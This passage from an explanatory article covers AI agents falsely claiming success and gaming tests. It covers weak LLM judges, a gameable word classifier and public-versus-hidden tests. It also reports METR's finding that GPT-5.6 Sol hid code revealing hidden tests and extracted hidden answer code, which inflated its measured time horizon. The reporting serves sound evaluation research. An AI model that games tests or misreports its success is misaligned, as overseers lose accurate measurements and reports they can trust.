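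A second model won't necessarily catch a false claim of success, because it may rely on the same misleading evidence. Advani asked five models to pick out the false claims in the customer-service conversations, using several different prompts. No combination of model and prompt had an AUROC above 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. Giving the models the official task specification made little difference. They tended to treat confident closing messages as evidence of success, though false claims contain such messages. Models from 2026 may do better, since the five included older ones such as GPT-4o.

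A much simpler program, which learned from labelled examples which words and phrases go with false claims, reached about 0.83. When Advani flagged the most suspicious 10 percent of conversations, the program found 72 percent of the false claims, compared with 13 percent for the best judge, but half of its flags were false alarms. The program also responds to wording rather than to the result. In a small test, rewriting honest admissions of failure in a confident style changed about 20 to 25 percent of the verdicts of both the program and the judges. An agent trained against this program could therefore learn to change its wording, much as a robot learns to exploit a fixed classifier.

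An outside test checks the result itself, but it can stop the agent only if the agent learns whether the test passed. In *Multi-step SWE*, agents could see the public tests but not the hidden ones, and they typically stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a program for laying out web pages that passed every public test but gave some elements the wrong size. Only two public tests covered this feature, compared with 22 hidden ones. The hidden tests were the better check, but the agent couldn't use them to decide when to stop.

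Developers could give the agent access to the hidden tests, or at least to their pass-or-fail results. The agent could then stop when the tests pass, but it could also study them and look for ways to pass them without doing the task.

### One model, three measurements

METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, encountered this problem in June 2026 when it tried to estimate the 50 percent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

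METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In its intermediate submissions for one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code that revealed information about the hidden tests. For another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

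An automatic test may accept such a run, so METR had to decide how to score it. The estimate depended heavily on the decision:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although all three come from the same set of runs. Counting cheating as success is clearly wrong if the aim is to find out which tasks the model can complete within the rules. But counting it as failure may underestimate the model, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. Leaving out the runs with cheating avoids both assumptions, but it removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which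 is why the interval for that estimate is so wide.

METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Based on other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend, it judged that the model's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of the best existing systems. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says it understood this review to be about confidential information and didn't change its conclusions as a result.
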